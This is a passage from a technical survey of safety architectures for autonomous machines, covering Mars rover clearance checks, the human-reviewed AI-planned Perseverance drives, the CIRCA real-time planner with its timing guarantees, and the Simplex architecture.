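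Another participant said of the robot's repeated questions that "it will ask you again and again until you give in". Fong and colleagues explain that the safeguards can seem inflexible when the robot is in danger, for example when it is moving fast in a cluttered area. The driver may not be able to tell a justified refusal from a persistent false alarm, and repeating the question doesn't help. A message that names the obstacle and shows it on the map would help the driver check whether the refusal is justified.

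Whether to allow an override depends on how serious it would be to lose the robot. Fong and colleagues mention military missions in which losing the robot may be acceptable if it achieves its goal. A planetary rover is irreplaceable, and its driver's information is less current than the rover's. The case for letting a pilot override an automatic system is stronger because the pilot is on board and sees the surroundings without delay.

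### Perseverance's clearance check

On Mars, the signal delay rules out steering by joystick, so drivers send a plan and the rover carries it out. NASA's Spirit and Opportunity rovers, which landed in 2004, used navigation software descended from the Carnegie Mellon work on Ratler. Perseverance, which landed in 2021, can check the ground while it drives. *Autonomous robotics is driving Perseverance rover's progress on Mars* (Verma, Maimone and colleagues, 2023) reports that the autonomous navigation system evaluated 88% of the 17.7 kilometres the rover drove in its first Martian year. By comparison, Nomad's stereo check covered an eighth of its route.

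The rover has six wheels on a jointed suspension, so its posture depends on the height of the ground under every wheel. Computing the exact posture takes repeated calculation at every point on every candidate path, which is too slow for the rover's radiation-resistant processor. *Fast Approximate Clearance Evaluation for Rovers with Articulated Suspension Systems* (Otsu, Matheron and colleagues, 2020) describes a faster method that computes safe bounds on the posture instead.

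For each wheel, the program finds the lowest and highest ground the wheel might touch near its expected position. It then calculates the worst body height, tilt and suspension angles those wheel heights allow. The path passes only if these worst cases stay within the rover's limits.

A simplified vehicle with one front and one rear wheel, 2 metres apart, shows how ranges of wheel height limit tilt and clearance. Suppose the front wheel will be between 10 and 20 centimetres above a reference level, and the rear wheel between 0 and 5. The steepest possible tilt is about 5.7 degrees, with the front wheel at 20 and the rear wheel at 0. The body is lowest when the wheels are at 10 and 0, which puts their midpoint at 5 centimetres. If the underside is 60 centimetres above that midpoint and the highest rock beneath it rises 30 centimetres above the reference level, the clearance is at least 35 centimetres.

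The two worst cases cannot happen together, since the front wheel cannot be at both 20 and 10 centimetres. The program does not have to determine which one will occur, because the true tilt and clearance are no worse than the calculated bounds as long as the true wheel heights lie within their ranges. However, it may reject a path the rover could have driven safely, especially among many rocks, where the range of possible heights under each wheel is wide.

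The bounds are guaranteed only for the terrain data the program receives. If the stereo map misses a rock, or a wheel slips outside the area the program considered for it, the calculation no longer covers the rover's actual position. The check is also geometric, so it cannot distinguish firm ground from soft sand of the same shape.

The rest of the navigation system can be much less reliable without weakening this protection. It ranks candidate paths by a quick estimate of their cost, then runs the clearance check on the most promising ones until it finds a safe path. *Machine Learning Based Path Planning for Improved Rover Navigation* (Abcouwer, Daftry and colleagues, 2021) proposes using a neural network to predict which ground the clearance check would reject. Accurate predictions save time by putting safe paths near the top of the list, and although wrong predictions waste time, the clearance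 check still has to approve the path.

### The drives planned with generative AI

*NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) describes two drives, of 210 metres on 8 December 2025 and 246 metres on 10 December. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which operates the rover, used Anthropic's Claude, a generative AI model, to choose the *waypoints*, the intermediate positions that define a route. This is normally the work of human planners on Earth, who usually place waypoints no more than 100 metres apart.

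The model used orbital images of Mars and terrain slope data to identify features such as bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples, and produced a continuous route with waypoints. This planning took place on Earth before the drive. The model did not steer the rover or respond to images from the rover's cameras along the way.

Before transmission, engineers on Earth ran the drive commands through a *digital twin*, a virtual replica of the rover, and checked more than 500,000 telemetry variables to make sure the commands were compatible with the flight software. According to Anthropic's own account, the engineers also reviewed the route and made minor changes. Ground-level images that the model had not seen showed sand ripples beside a narrow corridor more clearly, so the engineers divided that part of the route more finely.

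On Mars, the rover still had to choose its path between the waypoints on board, after the AI model had finished its work. NASA published an animation with its account, based on data from the second drive, that shows the alternative paths the navigation system considered from moment to moment and a height map made from data the rover collected as it drove.

| Task | Where it took place | Information used |
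|---|---|---|
| Choosing waypoints | Earth | Orbital images and slope data |
| Checking the drive commands | Earth | Digital twin of the rover |
| Choosing a path between waypoints | Mars | Terrain data collected during the drive |

The onboard stage covers hazards that the earlier stages could not. The orbital camera's images show roughly 25 to 30 centimetres of ground per pixel, so a rock large enough to endanger the rover may fill only a pixel or two, and a simulation on Earth cannot include a rock that nobody has detected. The rover's cameras can measure the rock from a few metres away, and the clearance check can then reject any path that would bring it too close to the rover's underside.

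With sand, the planner may catch a hazard that the safety layer misses, instead of the reverse. The AI model and the human reviewers could look for ripples and route the rover around them, while a clearance check that considers only shape may approve a smooth patch of soft ground. Perseverance can detect slipping by comparing successive images, but by then its wheels are already on the sand. In 2009, Spirit broke through a crust into soft soil and never got out.

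## CIRCA: turning an AI planner's output into guaranteed reactions

On RHINO and Perseverance, engineers wrote the safety check in advance, and the planner's proposals had to pass it. In the Cooperative Intelligent Real-Time Control Architecture (CIRCA), the planner itself works out which reactions the machine will need to stay safe in its next situation, and a separate program runs those reactions at guaranteed intervals. Musliner's 1993 doctoral thesis at the University of Michigan, *CIRCA*, describes the design and a prototype.

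The prototype controlled a simulated Puma robot arm. Parts arrive on a conveyor belt, and the arm must pick up each one before the next part pushes it off the end. Sometimes an emergency light comes on, and the arm must press a button beside it before a deadline. Dropping a part or pressing the button too late counts as a failure. The arm should also pack the parts into a box, but packing has no deadline.

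### Planning without a deadline

CIRCA has three subsystems. The *AI subsystem* produces a set of reactions, each with a maximum time between runs. The *scheduler* tries to fit them into a loop that meets every limit. The *real-time subsystem* runs only this loop, on its own processor. If the scheduler finds no workable loop, the AI subsystem has to revise the plan while the real-time subsystem keeps running the previous loop.

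The planner has no deadline because its search can take exponential time in the worst case (Musliner, Durfee and Shin, *Integrating Intelligence and Real-Time Control into Manufacturing Systems*).

Musliner argues that making the planner itself meet deadlines could force it to choose between stopping on time with a poor answer and missing the deadline to find a good enough one.

Engineers could avoid the conflict if they knew in advance how long a good enough answer would take, but that time is hard to predict even for simple calculations. Newton's method finds where a function equals zero by repeatedly improving a guess. In Musliner's examples, reaching a precision of 0.01 for the function x² takes 7 steps from a first guess of 1 and 11 steps from a first guess of 20. For e²⁵ˣ − 1, it takes 27 and 502 steps from the same two guesses.

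Engineers can also simplify a planner until its worst-case running time is short, but Musliner objects that this removes the open-ended search that made it useful. Without such simplification, the Procedural Reasoning System, an earlier architecture from which CIRCA's AI subsystem borrows, can provide a weaker guarantee. Under certain assumptions, it will begin reacting to every event within a fixed time, but it may not finish by any set time because new events may keep interrupting the response.

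In CIRCA, a slow planner can delay the packing, but it cannot make the arm drop a part, because the current loop keeps running.

### The world model

The guarantee depends on a model of everything that can happen to the machine, made up of states and the transitions between them. Musliner, Durfee and Shin (1995) also presented this model in a journal article, *World modeling for the dynamic construction of real-time control plans*.

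A *state* describes every relevant feature of the world at one moment, such as whether the gripper holds a part and whether the emergency light is on. A continuing process is also a feature, so "moving toward the box" remains part of the state until the arm arrives. A single *failure state* represents every violation of a safety rule.

Each transition has a minimum delay, minΔ, and a maximum delay, maxΔ. These are the earliest and latest times it can occur after the world enters a state that allows it.

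| Transition | Example | minΔ | maxΔ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | The emergency light comes on | 0 | Infinite |
| Temporal transition | The deadline for pressing the button passes | Greater than 0 | Infinite |
| Action | The arm presses the button | The reaction's shortest run time | The reaction's period plus its worst-case run time |

An infinite maximum means the transition may never occur. Events can happen at any moment, while temporal transitions need time to develop. The model contains no probabilities, because a guarantee has to cover unlikely events as well as likely ones.

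If an event led straight to failure, no controller could prevent the failure, because the event might occur with no delay. CIRCA can therefore protect a machine only where some time always passes between the first sign of danger and the failure.

### How an action makes failure unreachable

CIRCA prevents a failure by ensuring that an action always happens first. In a given state, an action *a* *preempts* a temporal transition *f* if

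maxΔ(a) < minΔ(f).

The action's latest time comes before the failure's earliest time, so the action always moves the world out of the original state before the failure can occur there. The planner can therefore delete that state's transition to failure from the model.

Deleting a transition may leave some states with no way in. The planner can also delete any of these states that the machine cannot start in, along with every transition out of them, and this may cut off further states. These deletions remove only what could never happen in the modelled world. If no remaining path leads from a starting state to the failure state, failure is unreachable.

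The plan must also keep the world out of states that its reactions don't cover. Musliner calls a set of states *safely controlled* if no event or remaining temporal transition leads out of it or to failure. This is a forward-invariant set, like the safe sets for a braking car, but it consists of discrete states instead of distances and speeds. Once the machine is in such a set, the same loop of reactions can protect it indefinitely.

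The planner builds the model as it plans, because listing every state first and then deleting most of them would be impractical. It begins with the possible starting states, adds every event and temporal transition that could follow, chooses an action for each state and then continues with the new states. If a state leads to failure and no available action is fast enough to prevent it, the planner goes back and changes an earlier choice. One version of the Puma problem had more than 5,100 possible states. The planner examined 330 of them, and its final plan confined the arm and its surroundings to 158.

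Musliner illustrates how timing affects the choice of action with the example of a person who is frying chicken when a child gets hurt. Leaving at once would let the oil catch fire, so the planner chooses to turn off the stove first. If an armed stranger enters instead, there may be no time to turn off the stove, so it chooses to leave immediately. Because the planner takes timing into account, programmers don't have to write a separate clean-up rule for each emergency.

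The same example shows a limitation. Suppose the chicken needs at least 5 minutes to cook and the oil needs at least 10 to ignite. A person would wait for the chicken and then turn off the stove. CIRCA plans to turn it off immediately, because only its own actions can preempt a failure. Temporal transitions in its model have no maximum delay, so there is no guarantee that the chicken will ever be done.

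### Test-action pairs and their periods

The planner outputs *test-action pairs* (TAPs). Each pair contains a condition to sense, an action to run if the condition holds, the worst-case time for both, and a maximum period between the starts of consecutive runs.

Suppose the emergency light comes on just after a test has sampled the sensors. That run misses the light, and the next may not begin until a full period P later. It then needs up to its worst-case run time C to complete the test and the action. The longest possible delay is

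maxΔ = P + C.

To preempt a failure whose minimum delay is D, the planner must therefore choose a period shorter than D − C. For example, if the minimum delay is 10 seconds and the reaction takes 2 seconds to run, the reaction must start at least once every 8 seconds.

The planner also shortens the tests, because long tests take time to run. In one Puma plan, pressing the button was the right action in 54 states, each described by 11 features. A program that builds decision trees reduced the test to checking only that the light is on and the gripper is empty. The shorter test also matches states outside the original 54, but those states can never occur in the model.

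### The emergency light

*The CIRCA Model of Planning and Execution* (Goldman, Musliner and colleagues, 1997) describes a version of the Puma problem in which failure can occur 30 seconds after the light comes on. Pressing the button takes at most 2 seconds, but the gripper must be empty.

CIRCA's planner begins with three broad states, which cover every situation with the light off, every situation with the light on, and failure. It cannot assign the button press to the "light on" state, because that state does not specify whether the gripper is empty, so it splits the state in two. If the gripper is empty, the arm can press the button and preempt the failure, but if it holds a part, the planner must find another action or make that state impossible to reach. In Musliner's thesis, the arm stops moving, puts the part on a table and then presses the button.

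The published plan includes these three pairs. The original output gives the times as whole numbers without units. They fit the rest of the example if they are in microseconds.

| Action | Condition | Maximum period | Run time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press the emergency button | Light on, gripper empty | 9.98 s | 2.52 s |
| Pick up an unfamiliar part | Light off, gripper empty, part on the conveyor is not square | 12.03 s | 3.54 s |
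| Pick up a familiar part | Light off, gripper empty, part on the conveyor is square | 12.03 s | 3.52 s |

The 2.52 seconds for the button presumably consist of the 2-second press and about half a second for the tests. If the gripper is empty when the light comes on, the arm presses the button within 9.98 + 2.52 = 12.50 seconds, well before the deadline.

If pressing the button were the only action needed, a period of up to 27.48 seconds would be enough. The much shorter period makes sense because the gripper may be full. Putting a part down does not restart the 30-second clock, so all the actions in the sequence have to share the time. Musliner gives the condition for a sequence of n actions as

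(P₁ + C₁) + (P₂ + C₂) + … + (Pₙ + Cₙ) < D.

The button press takes up 12.50 of the 30 seconds, which leaves 17.50 for whatever comes before it. If the arm is already still and putting the part on the table takes up to 3 seconds, including the tests, that test-action pair must run at least every 14.4 seconds. If the arm may be moving when the light comes on, stopping it must also fit into the 17.50 seconds.

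The condition limits only the total, so the planner still has to divide the time among the periods. Musliner considers two reactions that take 10 and 100 milliseconds and must both finish within 500. Subtracting their run times leaves 390 milliseconds to divide. Dividing it in proportion to the run times would give the short reaction a period of about 35 milliseconds, which is impossible because the long reaction can occupy the machine for 100 milliseconds uninterrupted. His method first gives each period enough time for the longest reaction and then divides the remainder in proportion. The periods become 117 and 272 milliseconds, and alternating the two reactions satisfies both.

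### Fitting the reactions into a loop

The real-time subsystem runs one pair at a time and never interrupts it. The scheduler therefore has to find an order in which no pair waits longer than its maximum period, even if every action runs and takes its worst-case time.

The scheduler does this by simulating the loop. The basic rule is to run the pair whose deadline comes first, but this can produce needlessly long schedules. In Musliner's example, pair A takes 4 seconds and must run every 10, while pair B takes 5 seconds and must run every 50. The basic rule runs A eleven times before running B once. Because A does not have to start until the sixth second, Musliner's scheduler runs B first. The resulting 9-second loop of B and A meets both limits. If B took 7 seconds, no schedule would work, because A leaves at most 6 seconds free between runs.

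Most schedules for the thesis version of the Puma problem contained 15 to 35 runs of pairs, and the scheduler produced them in well under a minute.

Running the three published pairs in turn takes at most 9.58 seconds, just within the button's 9.98-second limit. Even at their maximum periods, they reserve 84% of the real-time subsystem's time. Adding the hypothetical reaction for putting a part down would bring the total to about 105%, so the scheduler would reject the plan.

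Much of this reserved time goes unused, because the arm never needs to press the button and pick up a part in the same state. Musliner therefore implemented *composite* pairs, which run several tests in sequence and carry out only the first action whose condition holds. The scheduler can then reserve time for one action instead of several.

The order of the tests in a composite pair can determine whether it meets its deadlines. Suppose pair A needs 5 seconds for its test and 2 for its action, and must finish within 16 seconds of a change in the world. Pair B needs 1 second for each and must finish within 11. If A's test comes first, B's action may finish 7 seconds after the start, so the composite must start every 4 seconds, which is impossible because one run can last 7. If B's test comes first, the composite only needs to start every 8 seconds, and no run lasts longer than that. Musliner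 had not yet found a reliable method for choosing which pairs to combine.

The real-time subsystem accepts no interrupts, because a burst of them could delay a reaction by an unpredictable amount. It checks for every danger through scheduled tests and communicates with the planner inside scheduled pairs. In most of the experiments, the pair that received a new plan read at most 500 characters per run, which took about 15 milliseconds. If the planner sends nothing, the real-time subsystem does not wait.

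### Changing schedules and handling unfamiliar parts

A single loop can rarely cover everything a machine may have to do. A mobile robot might use one loop of reactions to follow a corridor, another to pass through a doorway and a third to work at a bench. Even if each loop is safe, the robot must also stay safe when it switches between them.

Musliner requires the two loops to share at least one state. The real-time subsystem may switch loops only in a shared state, where both sets of reactions can keep the machine safe. No event may lead from that state to one the loops do not share, because the event could occur during the switch and leave the machine in a situation the new loop cannot handle. If the passage of time could return the world to a state that only the old loop covers, the new loop must include an action that prevents this.

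For the mobile robot, a suitable shared state might be standing still at the end of the corridor. The old loop contains a pair that tests whether the robot has arrived there and whether the real-time subsystem has received a complete new schedule. If both are true, the subsystem changes a few memory pointers and starts the new loop. The scheduler includes the time for this change in the pair's run time.

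Sometimes the planner cannot determine in advance where the next switch should happen. It can then send a copy of the current schedule that differs only in having a new test for when to switch. The copy handles everything the current schedule handles, so the real-time subsystem can adopt it at any time. The planner then sends the next schedule, and the new test determines when it takes over.

The Puma arm needs a new schedule when a part with an unfamiliar shape arrives. At first it can pack only square parts. If a rectangular part arrives, working out how to pack it may take an unpredictable amount of time, but the arm still has to remove the part from the conveyor before the next one arrives.

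1. A test detects that the part is not square. The arm picks it up and puts it on the table.
2. Another pair tells the AI subsystem that an unfamiliar part has arrived.
3. The AI subsystem works out a packing method while the existing loop continues to handle new parts and the emergency light.
4. The scheduler checks the timing of the new set of reactions, and the real-time subsystem receives the schedule.
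5. The real-time subsystem switches to the new loop, and the arm can pack the rectangular parts waiting on the table.

The new schedule handles every situation that the old one did, so the switch can happen at any time. The arm's existing reactions must include stopping the conveyor if the table fills up before the new schedule is ready. Stopping the conveyor delays the packing but does not cause a failure.

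The planner had to consider 330 states with one possible part shape and 1,294 with two. Musliner replaced the individual shapes with two categories, known and unknown, which kept the number at 826 however many shapes there were. When the AI subsystem learns to pack rectangles, it changes the test for a known part from "square" to "square or rectangular" without changing the model's structure.

### What the proof assumes

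CIRCA's proof applies only to the world as its designers have modelled it. Musliner accepts this limit but argues that the guarantee is still valuable. He compares it to sending vital data with an error-correcting code, which corrects only known types of error but is better than no protection.

The designer must list every relevant feature of the world, every possible starting state and every way the state can change. The model can include actions with uncertain results, such as a hammer blow that may or may not drive a nail all the way in, but it must list each possible result. If a part can slip from the gripper and the model omits this, the plan may contain no reaction to it. The shortened tests may also give the wrong answer in an unlisted situation, because the planner removed every check that seemed unnecessary in the listed ones.

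The planning software must also be correct. Running it on a separate processor keeps a slow planner from delaying the reactions, but the scheduler checks only whether the reactions meet their time limits, not whether they are the right ones. If a bug caused the planner to overlook a path to failure, it could produce an unsafe plan that passed the timing check. This is weaker isolation than in Sha's sorting example, where the result is correct whatever the unverified program does.

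The delays must also be correct, because overestimating a minimum delay or underestimating a run time can invalidate the preemption condition. The thesis prototype did not fully meet this requirement because it ran on Unix, which could interrupt the real-time subsystem to do other work. Musliner measured a simple reaction that followed a cursor on a screen. It usually took about 5 milliseconds when the cursor was still and 12 when it moved, but some runs took more than 15 because the computer was using its disk. The prototype also processed each new schedule in a single step instead of in small pieces. Musliner concluded that a real-time operating system would solve the Unix problem, but he had not yet moved the prototype to one. The simulated arm therefore demonstrated the method without providing a strict timing guarantee.

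Finally, the sensors must report the state accurately, and the information must remain valid until the action is complete. Musliner calls this second requirement *predictive sufficiency* and illustrates it with a vehicle at a traffic light. The light stays yellow for at least 5 seconds before turning red, and the vehicle needs at most 3 seconds to check the light and cross. If the sensor detects green, the vehicle can cross safely even if the light turns yellow immediately afterward. If it detects yellow, the light may be about to turn red, so the vehicle must wait.

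The thesis prototype left this calculation to the designer. Goldman and colleagues later treated an action as a failure if the situation changed during the reaction so that the action no longer applied, which forced the planner to avoid such cases. They still assumed complete and correct knowledge of the state at the moment of each test. If the camera does not detect the emergency light, the arm will not press the button, no matter how often the test runs.

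## CIRCA when not every reaction can be guaranteed

If parts arrive too quickly or the emergency light comes on too often, there may be no loop of reactions that meets every deadline. Musliner describes three ways in which the AI subsystem detects this. The planner may try every combination of actions without finding one that prevents failure, or a timer may interrupt a search that has taken too long. Most often, the planner finds a safe plan but the scheduler rejects it.

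The AI subsystem can then weaken the plan instead of trying different actions. It can guarantee less or do some of the work less well.

### Reactions that run in leftover time

The mildest way to weaken a plan is to make a reaction optional. Musliner calls optional reactions *if-time* reactions. They have no guaranteed period, but when a guaranteed reaction's condition is false, the real-time subsystem can use what remains of that reaction's reserved time to run them.

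He tested this with a simple graphics program. The program had to move a solid box around a window at least once every 0.05 seconds. Whenever a user moved the mouse, it also had to draw a circle around the cursor at least that often. Moving a second, hollow box was optional. With the mouse still, the hollow box moved almost as often as the solid one. It moved less often as the user moved the mouse more, and it stopped when the mouse moved constantly.

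### Letting the arm drop parts

In the Puma problem, Musliner kept the guarantee for the emergency button but gave up the guarantee against dropping parts by deleting the possibility of a falling part from the planner's model. The arm still picked up parts, because packing them was one of its goals, but only in leftover time.

To show the benefit, Musliner plotted the highest rate of emergency alerts the scheduler could accommodate at each rate of part arrivals. With both guarantees in place, the plan could handle more frequent alerts only if parts arrived less often, and it could never handle parts more often than once every 33 seconds. Without the guarantee for parts, the curve was flat at the highest alert rate the arm could handle, because part arrivals no longer affected the schedule.

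He then ran the weakened plan with an alert every 25 seconds and counted how many of eight parts fell. He expected more parts to fall as they arrived faster, but the arm sometimes dropped many even at the slowest rate.

The cause was a tie between two goals. Once the planner no longer had to prevent falls, clearing the conveyor was worth no more than clearing the table, and the planner happened to choose the table. The arm would pick up a part from the table, put it back when the light came on, press the button and return to the table. The light came on often enough to keep the arm in this cycle while new parts fell off the conveyor.

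Musliner fixed this by giving the conveyor priority, but the results were still irregular. The arm dropped far fewer parts at five parts per minute than at rates just above or below. At five per minute, parts arrived every 12 seconds and alerts about every 25, so an alert tended to come just as the arm finished packing and its gripper was empty. At other rates, an alert could come just after the arm had picked up a part, and putting the part down used up much of the time before the next alert.

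Musliner had first expected the arm to drop more parts when parts arrived faster, and it did once he made the alerts arrive at random intervals of 25 to 30 seconds. These problems did not affect the guarantee for the emergency button, but the arm's performance outside that guarantee depended on an arbitrary choice and on coincidences of timing.

### Other ways to make a plan fit

| Change to the plan | Example | What the system gives up |
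|---|---|---|
| Ignore a route to failure | Assume parts never fall off the conveyor | The guarantee against dropping parts |
| Ignore an event | Assume the emergency light never comes on | Any response to the light |
| Change the timing of the environment | Slow the conveyor | Packing speed |
| Use a cheaper method | Place parts less precisely | Space in the box |
| Remove a test | Press the button without checking the gripper | Certainty that the action is appropriate |

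Ignoring the emergency light reduced the number of states the planner examined from 330 to 106. The arm could then handle a part every 27 seconds instead of every 33, but it had no reaction to the light, even in leftover time.

A faster method can preserve every guarantee. Precise placement took 4 seconds and needed no gap between parts, while coarse placement took 2.5 seconds and needed an inch of clearance on every side. With coarse placement, parts, alerts or both could arrive more often, but the box held an average of 26 parts instead of 45 in 100 simulated trials. Musliner reports that the packing density fell only from 70% to 59%, presumably because this figure counts the clearance as filled space.

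Removing a test is riskier. Without the gripper check, the arm could jam a part into the emergency button. But removing one test improved performance. The original plan stopped the arm on its way to the box whenever another part arrived. Without the test that triggered this stop, the arm finished packing the part it was carrying and, at 7.5 parts per minute, packed more parts on average. At slower and faster rates, the two plans performed about equally well.

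### The planner chooses what to protect

RHINO's planner could choose a poor sub-goal but could not change the stopping test, whereas CIRCA's planner decides which dangers the layer beneath it will guard against. If the planner leaves the emergency light out of the model, it can still prove that failure is unreachable, because the model no longer contains that failure. The real-time subsystem will run the resulting loop as reliably as any other.

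Musliner considers this flexibility a strength because the AI subsystem can compare a weakened plan with the original model and identify which failures have become possible, instead of relying on estimates or experiments. The trouble with the table shows the limits of this comparison, which could reveal that the arm might drop parts but not that the arm would spend its time on the table while they fell.

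In the prototype, a person chose which of these changes to make. Musliner suggested that a later version could weigh the probability and cost of each failure. That would automate the choice, but the protection would depend on how accurate those estimates were.

### Planning with fewer states

A faster planner has less need to leave out dangers to finish in time. The original planner was slow because the number of possible states grows exponentially with the number of features. Goldman, Musliner and colleagues (1997) address this in *Dynamic Abstraction Planning* by starting with a few broad states and adding detail only where the plan needs it, as in the split of the "light on" state.

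Leaving out detail does not hide a danger, because the planner treats an event as possible throughout a broad state if it is possible in any of the detailed situations that state covers. The planner may choose an action for the state only if the action can run in all of those situations. When the planner splits a state, it adds the detail only to that state.

On the largest Puma problem, the number of states fell from 826 to 89 and the planning time fell from 222 to 1.13 seconds. On a small artificial problem with only one feature, the method left nothing out and examined the same seven states as before. The new prototype did not yet work out all the timing requirements, so the time savings are approximate.

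### States that nobody planned for

An aircraft cannot stop in mid-air while its planner deals with a surprise. Atkins and Durfee (1997), in *Detecting and Reacting to Unplanned-for World States*, use a version of CIRCA that estimates how likely each change in the world is and ignores the least likely ones if the schedule does not fit. They add reactions that detect when the aircraft has entered a state the current plan does not handle:

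- A *dead-end state* is safe, but the current plan cannot reach the goal from it.
- A *removed state* is one that the planner left out because it was unlikely.
- An *imminent-failure state* is one that the planner thought unreachable and from which a single known transition leads to failure.

The planner lists the states of each kind, and a decision-tree program finds a short test that distinguishes them from the states the plan covers. If the test detects one of these states, the real-time subsystem reports the current state to the planner. The planner then builds a new plan that covers every state the aircraft might reach in the meantime.

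Atkins and Durfee tested this on an F-16 flight simulator by making the landing gear retract just after the aircraft began its final approach. In two runs without detection, the aircraft crashed, once by landing with its gear up and once by flying straight ahead until it ran out of fuel. In three runs with detection and a working gear control, the aircraft flew around again, lowered the gear and landed. In two further runs, the system detected the problem but had no action for lowering the gear. The aircraft landed in one of these only because the gear locked into place by itself, and in the other it circled until it ran out of fuel.

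These runs assumed that the aircraft was high enough and far enough from the runway for the new plan to arrive before a crash. Atkins and Durfee call the response "coincidentally real-time" because nothing limits how long replanning takes. Safety therefore depended on the planner's speed, a dependence CIRCA was designed to avoid. The tests also cannot detect a danger that involves a feature missing from the model.

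### Preparing for a failed processor

Some faults can be predicted and planned for before the flight. In *Planning and Resource Allocation for Hard Real-time, Fault-Tolerant Plan Execution*, Atkins, Abdelzaher and colleagues extend CIRCA to several processors and store a plan for each of these faults on a list, so that the aircraft can switch plans when one occurs without waiting for the planner.

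In the worked example, an aircraft has two processors. Avoiding collisions takes 58% of their combined capacity and staying on course takes 33%, which leaves 8% free. If one processor fails, the same tasks need 183% of the other's capacity.

A program then recommends which task to remove by comparing the value of the remaining tasks with the processing time they need. Atkins and colleagues had not yet developed a good way to calculate these values, so they gave every task the same value. The program therefore recommended removing collision avoidance, the task that needed more processing time.

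The planner replaces it with an emergency call to air traffic control. Controllers then clear the airspace and direct the aircraft to its destination. The new plan fits on one processor, but its safety now depends on the controllers. Hills are still a hazard after other aircraft have been cleared away, so the controllers' directions must also keep the aircraft away from the ground.

If no replacement fits, the planner ignores routes to failure, starting with the least likely, until the plan can be scheduled. The guarantee is then only probabilistic.

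### Checking the whole controller

Later versions of CIRCA at Honeywell changed how the planner checks timing. Goldman, Musliner and Pelican's *Model-based Verification for Automatic Synthesis of Real-time Controllers* illustrates the problem with a bomb in a room. Knowing how quickly a person can throw the bomb out of the window is not enough to establish safety, because its timer may have started before the person came in. Whether an action prevents a failure can therefore depend on how the system reached its current state.

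The planner uses *timed automata*, models that combine states and transitions with running clocks. Each time the planner chooses an action, a verification program checks the unfinished controller, provisionally treating states without an assigned action as safe. If the program finds a path to failure, the planner reconsiders the choices along that path.

The new model also includes processes that are certain to finish within a known time. The original planner could not wait for the chicken to cook because its model had no such processes.

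The Cassini spacecraft's arrival at Saturn is one example. If the device that measures the spacecraft's motion breaks while the engine is running, the spacecraft may go out of control after only 5 time units. A spare takes 45 to 90 time units to warm up, so switching it on after a breakdown would be too late. A safe controller therefore warms up the spare before the engine starts.

### Deciding what to plan next

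On a mission with several phases, a plan for one phase is useless if it arrives after that phase ends, even if a safe loop has been running in the meantime. *Deliberation Scheduling Strategies for Adaptive Mission Planning in Real-Time Environments* (Musliner, Goldman and Krebsbach, 2003) describes a version of CIRCA for teams of aircraft, which divide threats and goals among themselves by bidding. Each aircraft's mission planner decides which phase to plan for next and which threats and goals to include.

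They compared three ways of making this decision on simulated military aircraft flying the same mission. Each aircraft took off as soon as it had a take-off plan, which took less than a second to produce, and planned the rest in flight. It could face three kinds of missile and earn 200 points for destroying each of two targets. It did not have enough time to plan for everything.

| Rule for choosing the next planning problem | Result |
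|---|---|
| Shortest problem first | Survived the missile attacks but had no plan for either target when it was needed |
| Greatest expected gain | Destroyed by a missile in the attack phase |
| Greatest expected gain, with later gains counting for less | Survived and destroyed both targets |

The second aircraft had enough time to prepare for the missile that destroyed it, but it spent that time planning how to destroy the target in the next phase. The original planner put safety ahead of every other goal, but when protections are chosen by expected reward, planning to destroy a valuable target can take time from planning a defence against missiles. Giving less weight to later rewards solved the problem in this demonstration, but one deliberately lethal scenario is not enough evidence that it would work in general.

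### From simulated aircraft to hardware

The experiments with the Puma arm, the F-16 and the military aircraft were all simulated. Goldman, Musliner and Pelican also list mobile robots and a fixed-wing model aircraft among CIRCA's applications. They cite a 1998 paper for the model aircraft, but in 1999 Atkins and colleagues were still connecting CIRCA to their radio-controlled aircraft and described the experiments as in progress. Neither work reports flight results, so the evidence that CIRCA can protect a physical aircraft is much weaker than the evidence from simulation.

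*HyCIRCA* (Goldman, Bryce and colleagues, 2018) describes a descendant of CIRCA for teams of autonomous machines whose motion is too complex for the earlier models. The planner builds a controller without clocks, checks its timing with timed automata, and then, at a newly added third level, checks it against equations for the machines' continuous motion. Goldman and colleagues tested the system on firefighting scenarios with several uncrewed aircraft and on smaller problems.

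HyCIRCA was meant to run the motion check repeatedly while building the controller, but that took too much computation, so it runs the check only on controllers that have already passed the timing check.

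## The Simplex architecture: switching to a verified safety controller

CIRCA's planner decides which dangers the layer beneath it will guard against, whereas in the Simplex architecture engineers decide this before the machine starts. They design and verify one simple safety controller and work out the states from which it can keep the machine safe. An unverified advanced controller may then command the machine only while the machine stays within those states. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* uses Simplex as its basis for supervising learned controllers, but the architecture began as a way to change a factory's software without stopping production.

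### Upgrading a running plant

Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, of the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, describe the problem in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (1995). In one of their examples, a research department found a way to improve a plant's yield and quality and demonstrated it on a pilot plant. It needed only simple changes to a few hundred lines of control code. But the technician who wrote the code had left, and the last attempt to modify it had shut the process down and cost thousands of dollars. The line manager persuaded the company not to try again.

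The standard protection against computer failure was to run the same software on several computers and use the majority's output. This handles a broken computer but not a design error, because every copy contains the same error. It also leads to what Sha and colleagues call the *upgrade paradox*. Suppose a plant has three computers. If engineers upgrade one, the other two outvote it whenever the new software behaves differently, so even an excellent upgrade has no effect. If they upgrade two, the new software wins every vote, and a bug in it can bring down the plant.

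### Controllers that differ but meet the same requirements

The solution was to require only *analytic redundancy*, which two controllers have if they both satisfy a given set of requirements, even when their outputs differ. Sha and colleagues compare this to baby formula and mother's milk, which both meet an infant's basic nutritional needs, although the milk is better. Similarly, two controllers might heat a tank at different rates, and both would be acceptable if the temperature never exceeded its limit.

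The computers can then vote on the state of the plant instead of comparing their outputs. One computer leads and controls the plant while the others check that the plant meets the requirements. If a majority of them find a violation, they replace the leader. This resolves the paradox because a single upgraded computer can take control while two computers with the old software monitor it.

Sha and colleagues cite a proof that, in a group of three computers, a faulty leader is removed within twice the longest sampling period after its violation of the requirements becomes detectable. If the slowest computer samples the plant every 20 milliseconds, the faulty leader may stay in control for up to 40 milliseconds after that point. The requirements must be strict enough that the plant stays safe during that time.

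Simplex also lets engineers replace a controller without stopping the machine. The new controller first runs on live data while the system monitors its output without using it. Once the output settles, the system switches from the old controller to the new one. This avoids a jolt at the handover, but a controller that behaves well during the trial can still fail later. The machine therefore needs a safety controller that remains available after the upgrade.

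### One control cycle

Simplex has three parts: the advanced controller, the safety controller and the switching logic that chooses between them. Engineers verify the last two. A state is *recoverable* if the safety controller could take over there and the machine would never break a safety rule afterwards.

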